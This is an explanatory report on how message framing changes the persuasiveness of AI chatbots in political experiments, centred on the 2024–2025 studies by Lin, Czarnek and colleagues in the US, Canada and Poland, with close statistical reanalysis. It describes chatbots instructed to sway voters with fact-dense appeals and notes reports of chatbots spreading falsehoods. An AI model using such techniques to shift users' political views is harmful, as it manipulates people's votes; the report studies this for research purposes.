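# How Message Framing Affects the Persuasiveness of AI Chatbots

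## What message framing is and how its effects are measured

Message framing is the choice of content and style of appeal in a persuasive message whose goal is fixed. A campaigner who wants votes for a candidate can talk about the candidate's tax plan or honesty, and can support either with statistics or a story about one family. Since 2024, researchers have studied this choice with AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language using large language models (systems that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it). They instruct a chatbot to change people's political views, vary how it argues, and measure how much those views change. In other experiments, researchers keep the argument the same and vary who people believe is speaking.

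Much of this research examines the use of evidence. Chatbots that argue with facts have often, though not always, changed opinions more than chatbots that argue in other ways, and the reason is still unclear. People may find the arguments good, or they may defer to the chatbot as an authority. That deference could perhaps come from the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective or accurate than a person.

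### Terms

A policy appeal is an argument for a candidate or position based on policies and their effects. A personality appeal is based on a candidate's character and personal qualities. Experimenters usually set the framing through the chatbot's instructions. In an information prompt, for instance, they tell the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence. Claim density, which some papers call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation, whether true or false.

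*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents two arguments against plastic pollution that reach the same conclusion. One is full of statistics and citations of institutions, while the other is full of urgency and threat. The first looks better grounded, but the researchers point out that numbers and named sources can make a claim look well supported without making it true.

Psychologists often use "framing" in a narrower sense. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) describes the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Respondents chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. The first meant that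 400 people would die for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman calls this an equivalency framing effect, because the two descriptions are logically the same. An emphasis framing effect arises when a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others, as when a candidate talks about the economy and voters then judge the candidates on economic policy.

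Message framing in this report is close to emphasis framing but broader, because it also covers the kind of support an argument gets. It excludes equivalency framing, where respondents who switch programmes when "saved" is changed to "die" are reacting to wording alone. Someone who is persuaded more by five facts than by an anecdote has also learned five things, if the facts are true, so the larger change of mind may be reasonable.

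A personality appeal is also easy to confuse with a message tailored to the listener's personality. "She kept her word even when it was difficult" is a personality appeal, and a chatbot can say it to every voter. A chatbot that stresses safety to an anxious voter and adventure to a bold one is using personalization, which means adapting a message to what it knows about the listener. It can do this while discussing only policy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments comparing AI with human persuaders and recorded personalization as a separate variable, but only one of its twelve comparisons involved personalization.

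A source effect is a change in persuasion caused by who the audience thinks is speaking, with the message held constant. A message effect is a change caused by the content, with the apparent speaker held constant. The two are hard to separate in everyday politics because different politicians say different things. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated them by playing people speeches for and against immigration by Presidents Obama and Trump, along with identical speeches recorded by an actor. They found that leaders can influence beliefs beyond the content of what they say. Separating the two effects is even easier with a chatbot, since a researcher can keep the same program and change only the label on the screen.

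### How an experiment works

The following example and its numbers are invented. A research team wants to know whether a chatbot can raise support for free bus travel. It recruits 1,000 people, asks each to rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and randomly assigns them to five groups of 200. The control group chats with the bot about cooking. In the other four groups, the bot argues for free buses using either facts or stories, and is labelled on screen as either an AI or a human transport expert, with one group for each combination. Everyone then rates the idea again.

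| Invented group | Average before | Average after | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (cooking) | 50 | 51 | – |
| Facts, AI label | 50 | 59 | 8 |
| Stories, AI label | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| Facts, expert label | 50 | 60 | 9 |
| Stories, expert label | 50 | 59 | 8 |

The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion after the conversation between people randomly assigned to different conditions, usually in points on a 0–100 scale. For facts under the AI label, it is 59 − 51, or 8 points. Random assignment makes the groups start out alike on average, so any later gap between them comes either from the conversations or from chance. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Support in the control group rose by a point without any persuasion, perhaps because people answered the same question twice. The first ratings are still useful because the team can adjust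 for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

Facts beat stories by 4 points under the AI label but by only 1 point under the expert label. The difference between these advantages, 4 − 1 = 3 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the advantage of facts depends on the label. Comparing the labels gives the same result, since the expert label adds 1 point to facts and 4 points to stories. If the interaction were zero, the expert label would add the same amount to both.

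Interactions are hard to measure precisely. Suppose final ratings still have a standard deviation of 20 points after the team adjusts for people's starting opinions. The difference between any two groups then has a 95% margin of error of just under 4 points, but the interaction has a margin of about 5.5 because it is calculated from four groups. The 4-point advantage of facts under the AI label is therefore just statistically significant, the 1-point advantage under the expert label is not, and the 3-point interaction could easily be due to chance. These results don't support the claim that "facts work better only when people know they are talking to an AI", because a significant effect under one label and a non-significant effect under the other do not show that the effects differ. The team has to test the interaction itself, and halving its margin of error takes four times as many people.

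What the researchers ask afterwards matters as well. Hölbling and colleagues list changes in attitude, intentions and actual behaviour among the usual outcomes, and note that some studies instead ask people how effective a message seemed. That last measure may overstate real persuasion. (One can admire an argument and stay put.)

### Weighing arguments or following cues

The most influential account of why a label might help one message more than another is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who are both motivated and able to do this take what the model calls the central route, and they change their opinions if they find the arguments sound. People who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely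 on cues, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a continuum. According to the model, opinions formed by weighing arguments should last longer, resist counterargument better and predict behaviour better than opinions formed from cues.

A classic test used just the sort of crossed design described above. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers varied three things:

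- the arguments were strong (statistics and data) or weak (quotations, personal opinion and examples);
- the report behind the recording came, supposedly, from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class;
- the exam would start the following year, when it could affect the listeners, or in ten years, when it could not.

Personal relevance interacted with both argument quality and source expertise, as predicted. Argument quality mattered more when the exam was soon. The expert source produced significantly more agreement than the high-school class only when the exam was ten years away.

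This result does not prove that statistics persuade attentive people, because the design does not isolate statistics. Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments that had drawn favourable thoughts in a pretest and weak ones that had drawn objections, so the two sets differed in both the type of evidence and how convincing they were. The students also rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. The expert label raised that rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it more, from 4.9 to 7.6. A listener who calls a chatbot knowledgeable after a conversation may therefore be judging its arguments rather than expressing a prior faith in machines.

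The number of arguments is ambiguous in a similar way. Adding arguments gives careful listeners more to weigh, but it can also persuade careless ones by giving the impression that the position has a lot of support. Chaiken (1980) varied the message by changing the number of arguments and the source by changing the speaker's likability. People with little at stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, so they used eight in both of their own messages. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo that supports this objection. People who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than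 with one containing three. A high claim density could therefore persuade either through careful thought or as a cue, and a correlation between claims and opinion change is not enough to determine which.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that persuasion works through a single process rather than two routes. On that view, an expert's endorsement is one more piece of evidence, and respecting a source and weighing an argument are less distinct than in the two-route model.

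### What human campaigners achieve

Research on human campaigns provides a low baseline for judging how persuasive chatbots are. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In most weeks, they randomly assigned people in a new national sample to watch one campaign advertisement, two campaign advertisements, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

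Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects hide large effects of the right message on the right audience, as political scientists had often suspected they did. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and neither the sponsor nor the viewer's party made much difference. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was 0.07 points on the five-point scale, so even an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would have moved opinion by about 0.19 points, or just under 5 on a 0–100 scale.

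These results have limits as a benchmark. They measure the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, about candidates nearly everyone knew. According to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, Vavreck and two co-authors later studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found effects that were still small but significantly larger in races further down the ballot, such as those for the House. Comparing attack ads with promotional ads is also different from comparing facts with stories, or policy with character.

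Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, studied framings closer to those that chatbot researchers vary. They wrote or adapted 336 short arguments, covering 14 rhetorical types on both sides of 12 British policy issues, and asked 3,317 people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Appeals to expertise ranked highest on average. Arguments from costs and benefits also did well, while personal attacks and metaphors came last. Most types differed only modestly, and arguments of the same type varied much more. For example, a comparison with other countries was among the best arguments for nationalising the railways and among the worst for extending surveillance powers. Of seven other textual features the researchers checked, including the share of numerical and quantitative words, only length clearly predicted persuasiveness.

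Blumenau and Lauderdale had asked for ratings, so they ran a second experiment, with 6,600 people, to test whether highly rated arguments changed minds. Some participants read the strongest arguments for a policy beside the weakest against it, and others read the opposite mix. Support for a sugar tax differed by 19 percentage points between the two groups. This result isn't directly comparable to the much smaller effects of the advertisements, because Coppock and colleagues compared one advertisement with none in a presidential race, while this experiment compared two deliberately lopsided sets of arguments on an issue of middling importance. An experiment with one text on one issue still gives little evidence about a type of appeal. Chatbot experiments partly avoid this problem because the chatbot writes a new version of the appeal in every conversation, but they may still cover only one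 issue.

The broadest survey of message choices is O'Keefe and Hoeken's *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), which covers 1,149 studies of 30 such choices. It expresses the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message as a correlation. The median was about 0.10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Because this measures only the difference between versions, both could be highly persuasive, or neither. The correlation for positive versus negative political advertising was −0.01, effectively zero. The amount of evidence in a message had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.225. It was also one of only two choices for which a new study could be expected to find an effect in the same direction as the average, with a likely range of 0.04 to 0.395. Statistics were more persuasive than narratives by an average of only 0.044, and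 the likely range for a new study was −0.307 to 0.385.

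## Policy against personality in the 2024 US presidential election

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About half discussed a policy issue, and the rest discussed a personal quality such as integrity or compassion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that arguing for one candidate rather than the other shifted people's preferences by about 3.8 points on a 100-point scale in policy conversations and by about 1.9 points in personality conversations. The evidence that policy worked better is weaker than those two numbers suggest. The experiment also doesn't show why policy might have worked better, although at least one news report took the result as a sign that people treat chatbots as authorities on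 policy.

### How the experiment worked

Participants first rated their preference between the candidates from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). They also rated how likely they were to vote and said whom they would choose if the election were that day. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported Harris or one that supported Trump and, independently, to a conversation about policy or about personality. Each of the four resulting groups had between 559 and 590 people.

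People in the policy groups picked the issue that mattered most to their vote from a list of 19, including the economy, abortion rights and immigration. Those in the personality groups picked from 19 qualities, including integrity, humility and decisiveness. Participants then wrote briefly about why the topic mattered and how the candidates differed on it. The chatbot received these answers and the person's initial ratings, and the two exchanged three rounds of messages. The chatbot could also search the web. One AI model decided whether a search would help, a second ran it, and a third wrote the replies. Afterwards, participants answered the main questions again.

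The chatbot's goals were to move people towards its candidate, and to make that candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely to. Lin and colleagues told it to be subtle, respectful and "fact-based". They changed only the topic between the two kinds of conversation, so even when the topic was character, they told the chatbot to focus on its candidate's "qualifications, policies, and vision for the future".

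Some personality conversations contained a good deal of policy. In one, the pro-Trump chatbot cited economic growth and tax reform as evidence of Trump's integrity. In another, the pro-Harris chatbot argued that Harris was consistent by citing her commitment to healthcare, racial justice and immigration reform. The lists of policy issues and personal qualities also overlapped, with "leadership style" among the issues and "experience" and "competence" among the qualities. The experiment therefore compares conversations that started from an issue with conversations that started from a trait. A sharper contrast, between pure policy appeals and pure personality appeals, might have produced a larger difference.

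Unlike the invented bus experiment, this one had no control group. Its persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of Nature, puts the effect at around 2–3 points and describes it as larger than the average effect of political advertising. Coppock and colleagues found an effect of a little over 1 point when they compared real advertisements with a placebo. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the average person about 1.4 points from where a neutral conversation would have left them, which is not far from the advertising figure.

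The effect was larger than average among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. Most supporters were already at or very near the end of the scale, so they had little room to move.

### The size of the policy advantage

The main result comes from a regression that Lin and colleagues preregistered. It predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the chatbot they talked to, the kind of topic, and all the interactions among these. The model accounts for 94% of the variation in final ratings, mostly because of the first ratings, which is why the experiment could detect a shift as small as 2 or 3 points.

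In the regression, the average gap between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris conditions was 2.879 points (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 3.74). The interaction between chatbot and topic was 0.929 (0.07 to 1.79, p = .035).

The interaction is in an awkward unit. Lin and colleagues coded personality as 0 and policy as 1, and then standardised the result, so 0.929 is the change in the gap per standard deviation of topic. Because 1,163 people discussed policy and 1,143 discussed personality, almost an even split, one standard deviation is half the distance between the two. Policy sits 0.991 standard deviations above the average and personality 1.009 below it, which gives:

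- **Policy:** 2.879 + (0.929 × 0.991) = 3.80 points
- **Personality:** 2.879 − (0.929 × 1.009) = 1.94 points

Policy conversations were more persuasive than personality conversations by an estimated 1.86 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 3.58 and is twice as wide as the interval for the interaction. The data fit a negligible advantage about as well as one of 3.5 points, so they do not establish that policy conversations were twice as persuasive.

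A barely significant estimate is also likely to be too large. In this experiment, a difference had to exceed about 1.7 points to be significant. If the true advantage of policy were 1 point, most samples would not show a significant difference, and those that did would overestimate the advantage.

Whether the result is statistically significant also depends on whether 3% of the sample is included. When Lin and colleagues repeated the regression without 65 people who had failed an attention check, the interaction fell to 0.797 (−0.05 to 1.64, p = .066). The advantage of policy shrank from about 1.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The change is small, though, and the second estimate still favours policy.

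The number of tests is a further problem, because researchers who run many tests will find some significant results by chance. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article, one referee objected that the interaction would not remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple testing. Lin and colleagues responded by applying a related method by Storey and Tibshirani, which gave the interaction an adjusted value of 0.022.

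The adjusted p-value of 0.022 is lower than the uncorrected 0.035. This can happen because the Storey–Tibshirani method multiplies the Benjamini–Hochberg value by an estimate of the share of tests in which there is no real effect, and that share is small when many results in the batch are strong. Lin and colleagues' figures imply a share of at most 0.37, because another term in the same regression has a p-value of 0.768 and an adjusted value of 0.285, and the share cannot be larger than the ratio of the two. Dividing 0.022 by 0.37 gives a Benjamini–Hochberg value of at least about 0.06. The referee was therefore right about that procedure, and whether the finding is significant depends on which of two respectable corrections is used. In the finding's favour, Lin and colleagues had planned this test before they saw the data.

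The regression also gives a rough estimate of the policy advantage for each chatbot. Talking about policy rather than personality moved people about 1.4 points further towards Harris with the pro-Harris chatbot, but only about 0.4 points further towards Trump with the pro-Trump one. This difference of 1 point has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be noise, and the data don't support the claim that policy appeals helped Harris and not Trump.

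### Turnout and vote choice

Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between policy and personality conversations on any of their measures of voting, though policy conversations might be expected to change more votes if they were more persuasive. The figures for each topic in the table below, and the differences between them, come from applying the same arithmetic to their regressions, with some rounding. Turnout is in points on a 0–100 scale of voting likelihood, and vote choice is in percentage points.

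| Outcome | Effect with policy | Effect with personality | Difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.6) | .035 |
| Turnout, Trump supporters | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 (−1.1 to 4.1) | .263 |
| Turnout, Harris supporters | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.4) | .755 |
| Would vote for Harris | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 (−1.6 to 3.6) | .448 |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 (−1.8 to 3.0) | .617 |

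All five differences are in the same direction, and every interval in the last four rows includes an advantage of nearly 2 points, so these results don't contradict the finding on candidate preference. But they give it no independent support, because the same people answered all the questions and an unusual sample would shift several answers together.

The turnout questions were a poor test because more than half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left them no room to rise. Vote choice is closer to what a campaign cares about. It is also a stricter measure, since, as another referee pointed out, someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale has been persuaded a little but is no closer to switching sides. Lin and colleagues found that the chatbots changed vote choice by 2 or 3 points overall, though this analysis was not part of their registered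 plan. They could not detect any difference between topics in this effect.

Starting from a policy issue therefore probably moved people's stated preference a little further than starting from a personal trait, but the experiment gives no good evidence that policy conversations win more votes. Lin and colleagues contacted 1,936 of the participants again, an average of 41 days later, and estimated that slightly more than a third of the initial change in preference remained. If the effects of both kinds of conversation faded at that rate, the policy advantage would have shrunk to about 0.6 points.

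### Why policy might have worked better

Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the article and later wrote a commentary on it, called the comparison of policy with character "intriguing but underdeveloped" and asked about its purpose. Lin and colleagues answered that they wanted to see whether chatbots persuade better by discussing policy or personal characteristics, a question that earlier election scholars had treated as central. They did not design the study to test a particular explanation for any difference.

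Random assignment rules out some explanations. The people who discussed policy had the same initial preferences, on average, as those who discussed personality, and they were no more likely to drop out. The chatbots in both groups also shared the same instructions, so those in the policy groups were not specifically told to be factual. But conversations about policy and personality differ in several ways, and the experiment varied all of them together.

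**Policy conversations may contain more facts.** In one message about taxation, the pro-Trump chatbot described a proposal for a 25% minimum tax on households worth more than $100 million, then calculated a bill of $18.75 million on a portfolio that grew from $50 million to $125 million. In a message about character, the pro-Harris chatbot wrote that Harris was known for her transparency and that this fostered trust. A reader can check each line of the tax message but almost nothing in the character message. Other personality messages were more specific, citing a Pew poll about female presidents or Harris's programmes to reduce reoffending.

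A separate analysis gives this explanation some support. Lin and colleagues had two AI models score every conversation for its use of 27 persuasive strategies, then checked which strategies went with larger changes of opinion, adjusting for topic and other factors. According to Vargiu and Nai, giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors. This correlation doesn't show that facts changed people's opinions, because each chatbot adapted to the person it was talking to, and people who are open to persuasion may ask more factual questions. Lin and colleagues later got better evidence that facts matter by forbidding chatbots in Canada and Poland to use them. But facts could make chatbots more persuasive in general without explaining the gap between policy and personality. To test whether they explain it, researchers would need to vary the topic and the density of factual claims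 separately, for example by having some chatbots make as many checkable claims about integrity as others make about taxes.

**Voters may already have made up their minds about character.** By the summer of 2024, most Americans had probably decided whether Trump was honest, but many could still learn something about his education policy. Argyle (2025), in the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, observes that views of prominent national candidates tend to resist change, while attitudes to less prominent policy questions are more flexible. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that their effects were smaller in the US than in Canada and Poland because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that further information added less.

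This could also explain why the pro-Harris chatbot seemed to gain more from policy, if Harris's plans were less familiar than Trump's. But that pattern is uncertain, and both chatbots discussed both candidates. Everyone also talked about the issue or trait they cared about most, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people may already have heard most of the information on that subject, which would weaken policy conversations too. Repeating the comparison with candidates whom voters barely know would help show whether familiarity matters. The Canadian and Polish elections involved less familiar candidates, but Lin and colleagues dropped the personality conversations there because policy had worked better in the United States.

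**The chatbot may have had more to respond to in the policy groups.** Before the conversation, participants in those groups explained why they agreed or disagreed with the candidates' positions, while those in the personality groups explained why the candidates might differ on the trait. Answers to the first question give the chatbot an objection to address, and answers to the second may not. Lin and colleagues report that in the American experiment, conversations in which the chatbot responded to a person's particular beliefs and concerns tended to change more minds. This is also a correlation, and it did not replicate well in their later experiments, but some of the policy advantage could come from the questionnaire.

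**People may grant chatbots authority on policy.** A machine that can search the web might seem better suited to explaining a tax plan than to judging whether someone is compassionate. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find* interpreted the results this way, suggesting that people probably "view the chatbots as having some authority on the matter". One of the referees had similarly proposed that people perceive an AI that focuses on policy as more objective, which would be a case of the machine heuristic. Lin and colleagues thought this unlikely because labelling the same persuader as human or AI had made no significant difference in other experiments. They instead credited the chatbot's ability to find facts relevant to each person's concerns.

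Their own experiment can't settle the disagreement because every participant knew they were talking to an AI. With no human persuader or human label for comparison, it could not measure a source effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* goes further, opening with the suggestion that lists of facts rarely change minds unless a bot supplies them. The experiment can't confirm this either, because a well-briefed human with the same facts might have done just as well in these conversations.

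After the conversation, participants rated their trust in AI technologies such as ChatGPT. Among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, trust was about 0.9 points higher after policy conversations than after personality conversations, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.8. The difference was smaller for the pro-Trump chatbot. The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence against the authority explanation, in which discussing policy makes the chatbot look like an expert, because someone can defer to a chatbot about tariffs without changing their general opinion of AI.

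The evidence that deference played a part is no stronger. Lin and colleagues found across their experiments that people who trusted AI more tended to change their minds more. Deference could explain this, but people who distrust AI may also just disbelieve the facts it gives them. The chatbots still had significant effects on people with low trust.

Sources differ on whether participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the article, states that they did, as does Gizmodo's report. But according to Lin and colleagues' account of the procedure, they told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". In the debriefing, they explained that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade and that nobody should treat its messages as impartial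 advice.

People who have just heard that a chatbot is neutral have more reason to defer to it than people who know it is campaigning. All four groups received the same description of the chatbot as neutral, so the description cannot by itself explain why policy arguments did better. It could still have helped policy arguments more than personality arguments, if neutrality matters more for a tax plan than for a candidate's humility. A researcher could test this by describing the chatbot as neutral to some people and as a campaigner to others, in both policy and personality conversations, and checking whether the advantage of policy shrinks when people know which candidate the chatbot supports.

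## Taking the facts away in Canada and Poland

The American experiment linked facts to persuasion only through a correlation. Lin and colleagues tested the link directly in 2025 by telling some chatbots not to use facts and evidence. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Liberal leader Mark Carney or Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski of the centrist-liberal Civic Coalition or Karol Nawrocki, who was backed by the right-wing Law and Justice party. According to the news service Science in Poland, the Canadian experiment took place in the week before the April election and the Polish one in the two weeks before the May election.

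Without facts, the chatbots lost 59% of their persuasive effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. Losses this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the missing facts may not have caused all of the loss, because the researchers' instructions removed more than facts.

### What the chatbots could say

The procedure was close to the American one, except that everyone discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them and nobody discussed personality. The ordinary chatbots had almost the same instructions as the American ones, which also told them to use analogies and metaphors and to address the person's concerns.

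For the no-facts chatbots, Lin and colleagues deleted the instructions to be fact-based and to counter arguments. They told these chatbots to keep things general and avoid specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies. They also banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy based on reasons.

One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy. It mentioned a proven track record but nothing that Carney had done. A Polish chatbot that was allowed to use facts cited Trzaskowski's work on transport and education as mayor of Warsaw.

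Two AI models scored the conversations for persuasive strategies. The no-facts chatbots used far less evidence, but they also did less to answer objections in advance or to prompt people to think critically. In the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues explain that the chatbots turned instead to stories, rapport, positive associations and enthusiasm.

### The size of the loss

The persuasive effect is again the gap in final ratings between people who talked to opposing chatbots. In Canada, this gap fell from 10.05 points with ordinary chatbots to 4.17 without facts, a drop of 5.88. In Poland, it fell from 9.94 points to 2.20, a drop of 7.74. The table also includes two other Polish conditions. The intervals for the reduced gaps come from combining Lin and colleagues' standard errors.

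| Chatbots | People | Gap in points (95% interval) | Change from ordinary (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, ordinary | 766 | 10.05 (7.5 to 12.6) | – |
| Canada, no facts | 764 | 4.17 (1.9 to 6.5) | −5.88 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland, ordinary | 523 | 9.94 (6.7 to 13.2) | – |
| Poland, no facts | 539 | 2.20 (−0.2 to 4.6) | −7.74 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Poland, non-personalized | 518 | 8.36 (5.3 to 11.4) | −1.58 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
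| Poland, non-specific | 538 | 8.12 (5.0 to 11.2) | −1.82 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

The Canadian chatbots still persuaded people without facts. In Poland, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But the drop in persuasion from removing facts differed by only 1.9 points between the two countries, with a margin of error of about 5.3, so these results don't show that facts mattered more in Poland.

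In both countries, the no-facts chatbots were less persuasive than the ordinary ones, whichever candidate they supported. In Canada, the average person moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to an ordinary pro-Carney chatbot and 2.0 points after talking to a no-facts one. The corresponding shifts towards Poilievre were 5.2 and 2.5 points. In Poland, the shift towards Trzaskowski fell from 5.2 points to 1.9, and the shift towards Nawrocki from 5.2 to 0.4.

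Lin and colleagues also report that Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking with the no-facts chatbot for Nawrocki. This is weaker evidence because it is only a before-and-after change. People who start near the end of a scale tend to give less extreme answers the second time, and the experiment had no neutral conversation to show how far these supporters would have moved anyway.

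Some accounts, such as *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), report that the Canadian and Polish chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, a senior author of the study, called "a shockingly large effect". This figure differs from the 10-point gaps in the table because it covers only people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, while the gaps cover everyone and compare two opposing chatbots.

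Lin and colleagues see their results as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people discount facts that challenge their own side. The large effects on opponents count against a strong version of those theories, but they don't show whether people weighed the facts or took them as a cue.

### Votes

The ban on facts also reduced the effect on vote choice, most clearly for Poilievre. People who talked to the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot were 9.8 percentage points more likely to choose him than people who talked to the ordinary pro-Carney one. With the ban, this difference fell to 2.9 points. The table shows the results for all four candidates, in percentage points.

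| Would vote for | Effect of ordinary chatbots | Change without facts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 8.4 | −4.1 (−8.6 to 0.5) |
| Poilievre | 9.8 | −6.9 (−11.0 to −2.8) |
| Trzaskowski, first round | 9.5 | −2.8 (−8.9 to 3.3) |
| Nawrocki, first round | 6.3 | −4.4 (−9.3 to 0.6) |
| Trzaskowski, runoff | 11.4 | −5.7 (−12.1 to 0.6) |
| Nawrocki, runoff | 13.3 | −7.7 (−14.5 to −1.0) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that facts are important for persuading people to vote for Poilievre. The estimate for Carney is in the same direction and its interval only just includes zero, so there is little reason to think facts helped the Conservative but not the Liberal. In Poland, removing facts significantly reduced persuasion only for Nawrocki in the runoff. The runoff analysis was exploratory, and this result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Even so, all six estimates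 are negative, and the Canadian results give better evidence of an effect on votes than the American comparison of policy and personality.

### Removing other things

The other two Polish conditions help show whether any restriction would have reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness as much. In the non-personalized condition, Lin and colleagues gave the chatbot no information about the person and told it to offer reasons that would appeal to a broad audience. It could briefly acknowledge what the person had written but not adapt to it. In the non-specific condition, the chatbot had information about the person, but the researchers gave it no advice on how to persuade.

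Neither change made a significant difference to candidate preference. But the estimates are imprecise, and each interval includes a loss of 6 points, more than half of the original effect. For the non-specific condition, Lin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of about 24 in favour of no difference. This means the data were about 24 times as likely if the advice had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified, so the number depends partly on that alternative.

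In a direct comparison, the gap between opposing chatbots was 6.2 points smaller without facts than without personalization (interval 2.3 to 10.0). Banning facts therefore reduced persuasion more than banning personalization did, even if personalization helps somewhat.

The results for turnout were less consistent, which makes it hard to draw a general lesson from them. The ordinary pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters by 4.4 points, and this gain disappeared in the non-personalized and non-specific conditions. But among Nawrocki's supporters, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot did better in the non-specific condition than with the full instructions.

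As referees, Vargiu and Nai asked whether the chatbots were polite and factual only because the researchers had told them to be. In the non-specific condition, which left out that advice, the chatbots used nearly the same strategies, including plenty of facts. The main difference was that they told fewer stories.

### Why removing facts is different from adding them

Since these chatbots use facts without being told to, banning facts and asking for more of them test different things. Suppose a chatbot's first five facts raise persuasion by 6 points and the next twenty add nothing. A ban on facts would lower persuasion by 6 points, while an information prompt that raised the number of facts from five to 25 would have no effect. The Canadian and Polish results show that chatbots do much worse when they use almost no facts, but not that an already factual chatbot would do better with more.

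The results also don't show that facts account for 78% of the persuasion in Poland. If a statistic and an argument persuade only together, removing either one could destroy most of the effect, so the two losses could add up to more than 100%. And a chatbot that can't use facts has to fill its messages with something else, so the experiments compare facts with metaphors and encouragement rather than with no message.

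Discussing policy is different from using facts and evidence, though Nature Asia gives the first as an example of the second. Every conversation in Canada and Poland started from a policy issue, yet chatbots barred from using facts were much less persuasive, so starting from policy can't by itself explain why the other chatbots persuaded people more. But the experiments can't fully separate the effects of policy and facts, because the ban also kept chatbots from describing a candidate's policies in any detail.

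Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that banning facts may make a chatbot worse in general. If so, some of the lost persuasion comes from that general decline rather than from the missing facts. One referee had a similar worry, calling the no-facts instructions "extremely lobotomizing" and doubting that they could produce meaningful messages. Lin and colleagues responded by publishing examples, including the captain and the gardener. These are fluent and argue for the candidate, but a fluent chatbot can still respond poorly to what a voter says. A voter who explains why a particular tax is hurting her business, and hears about gardening in reply, may feel ignored.

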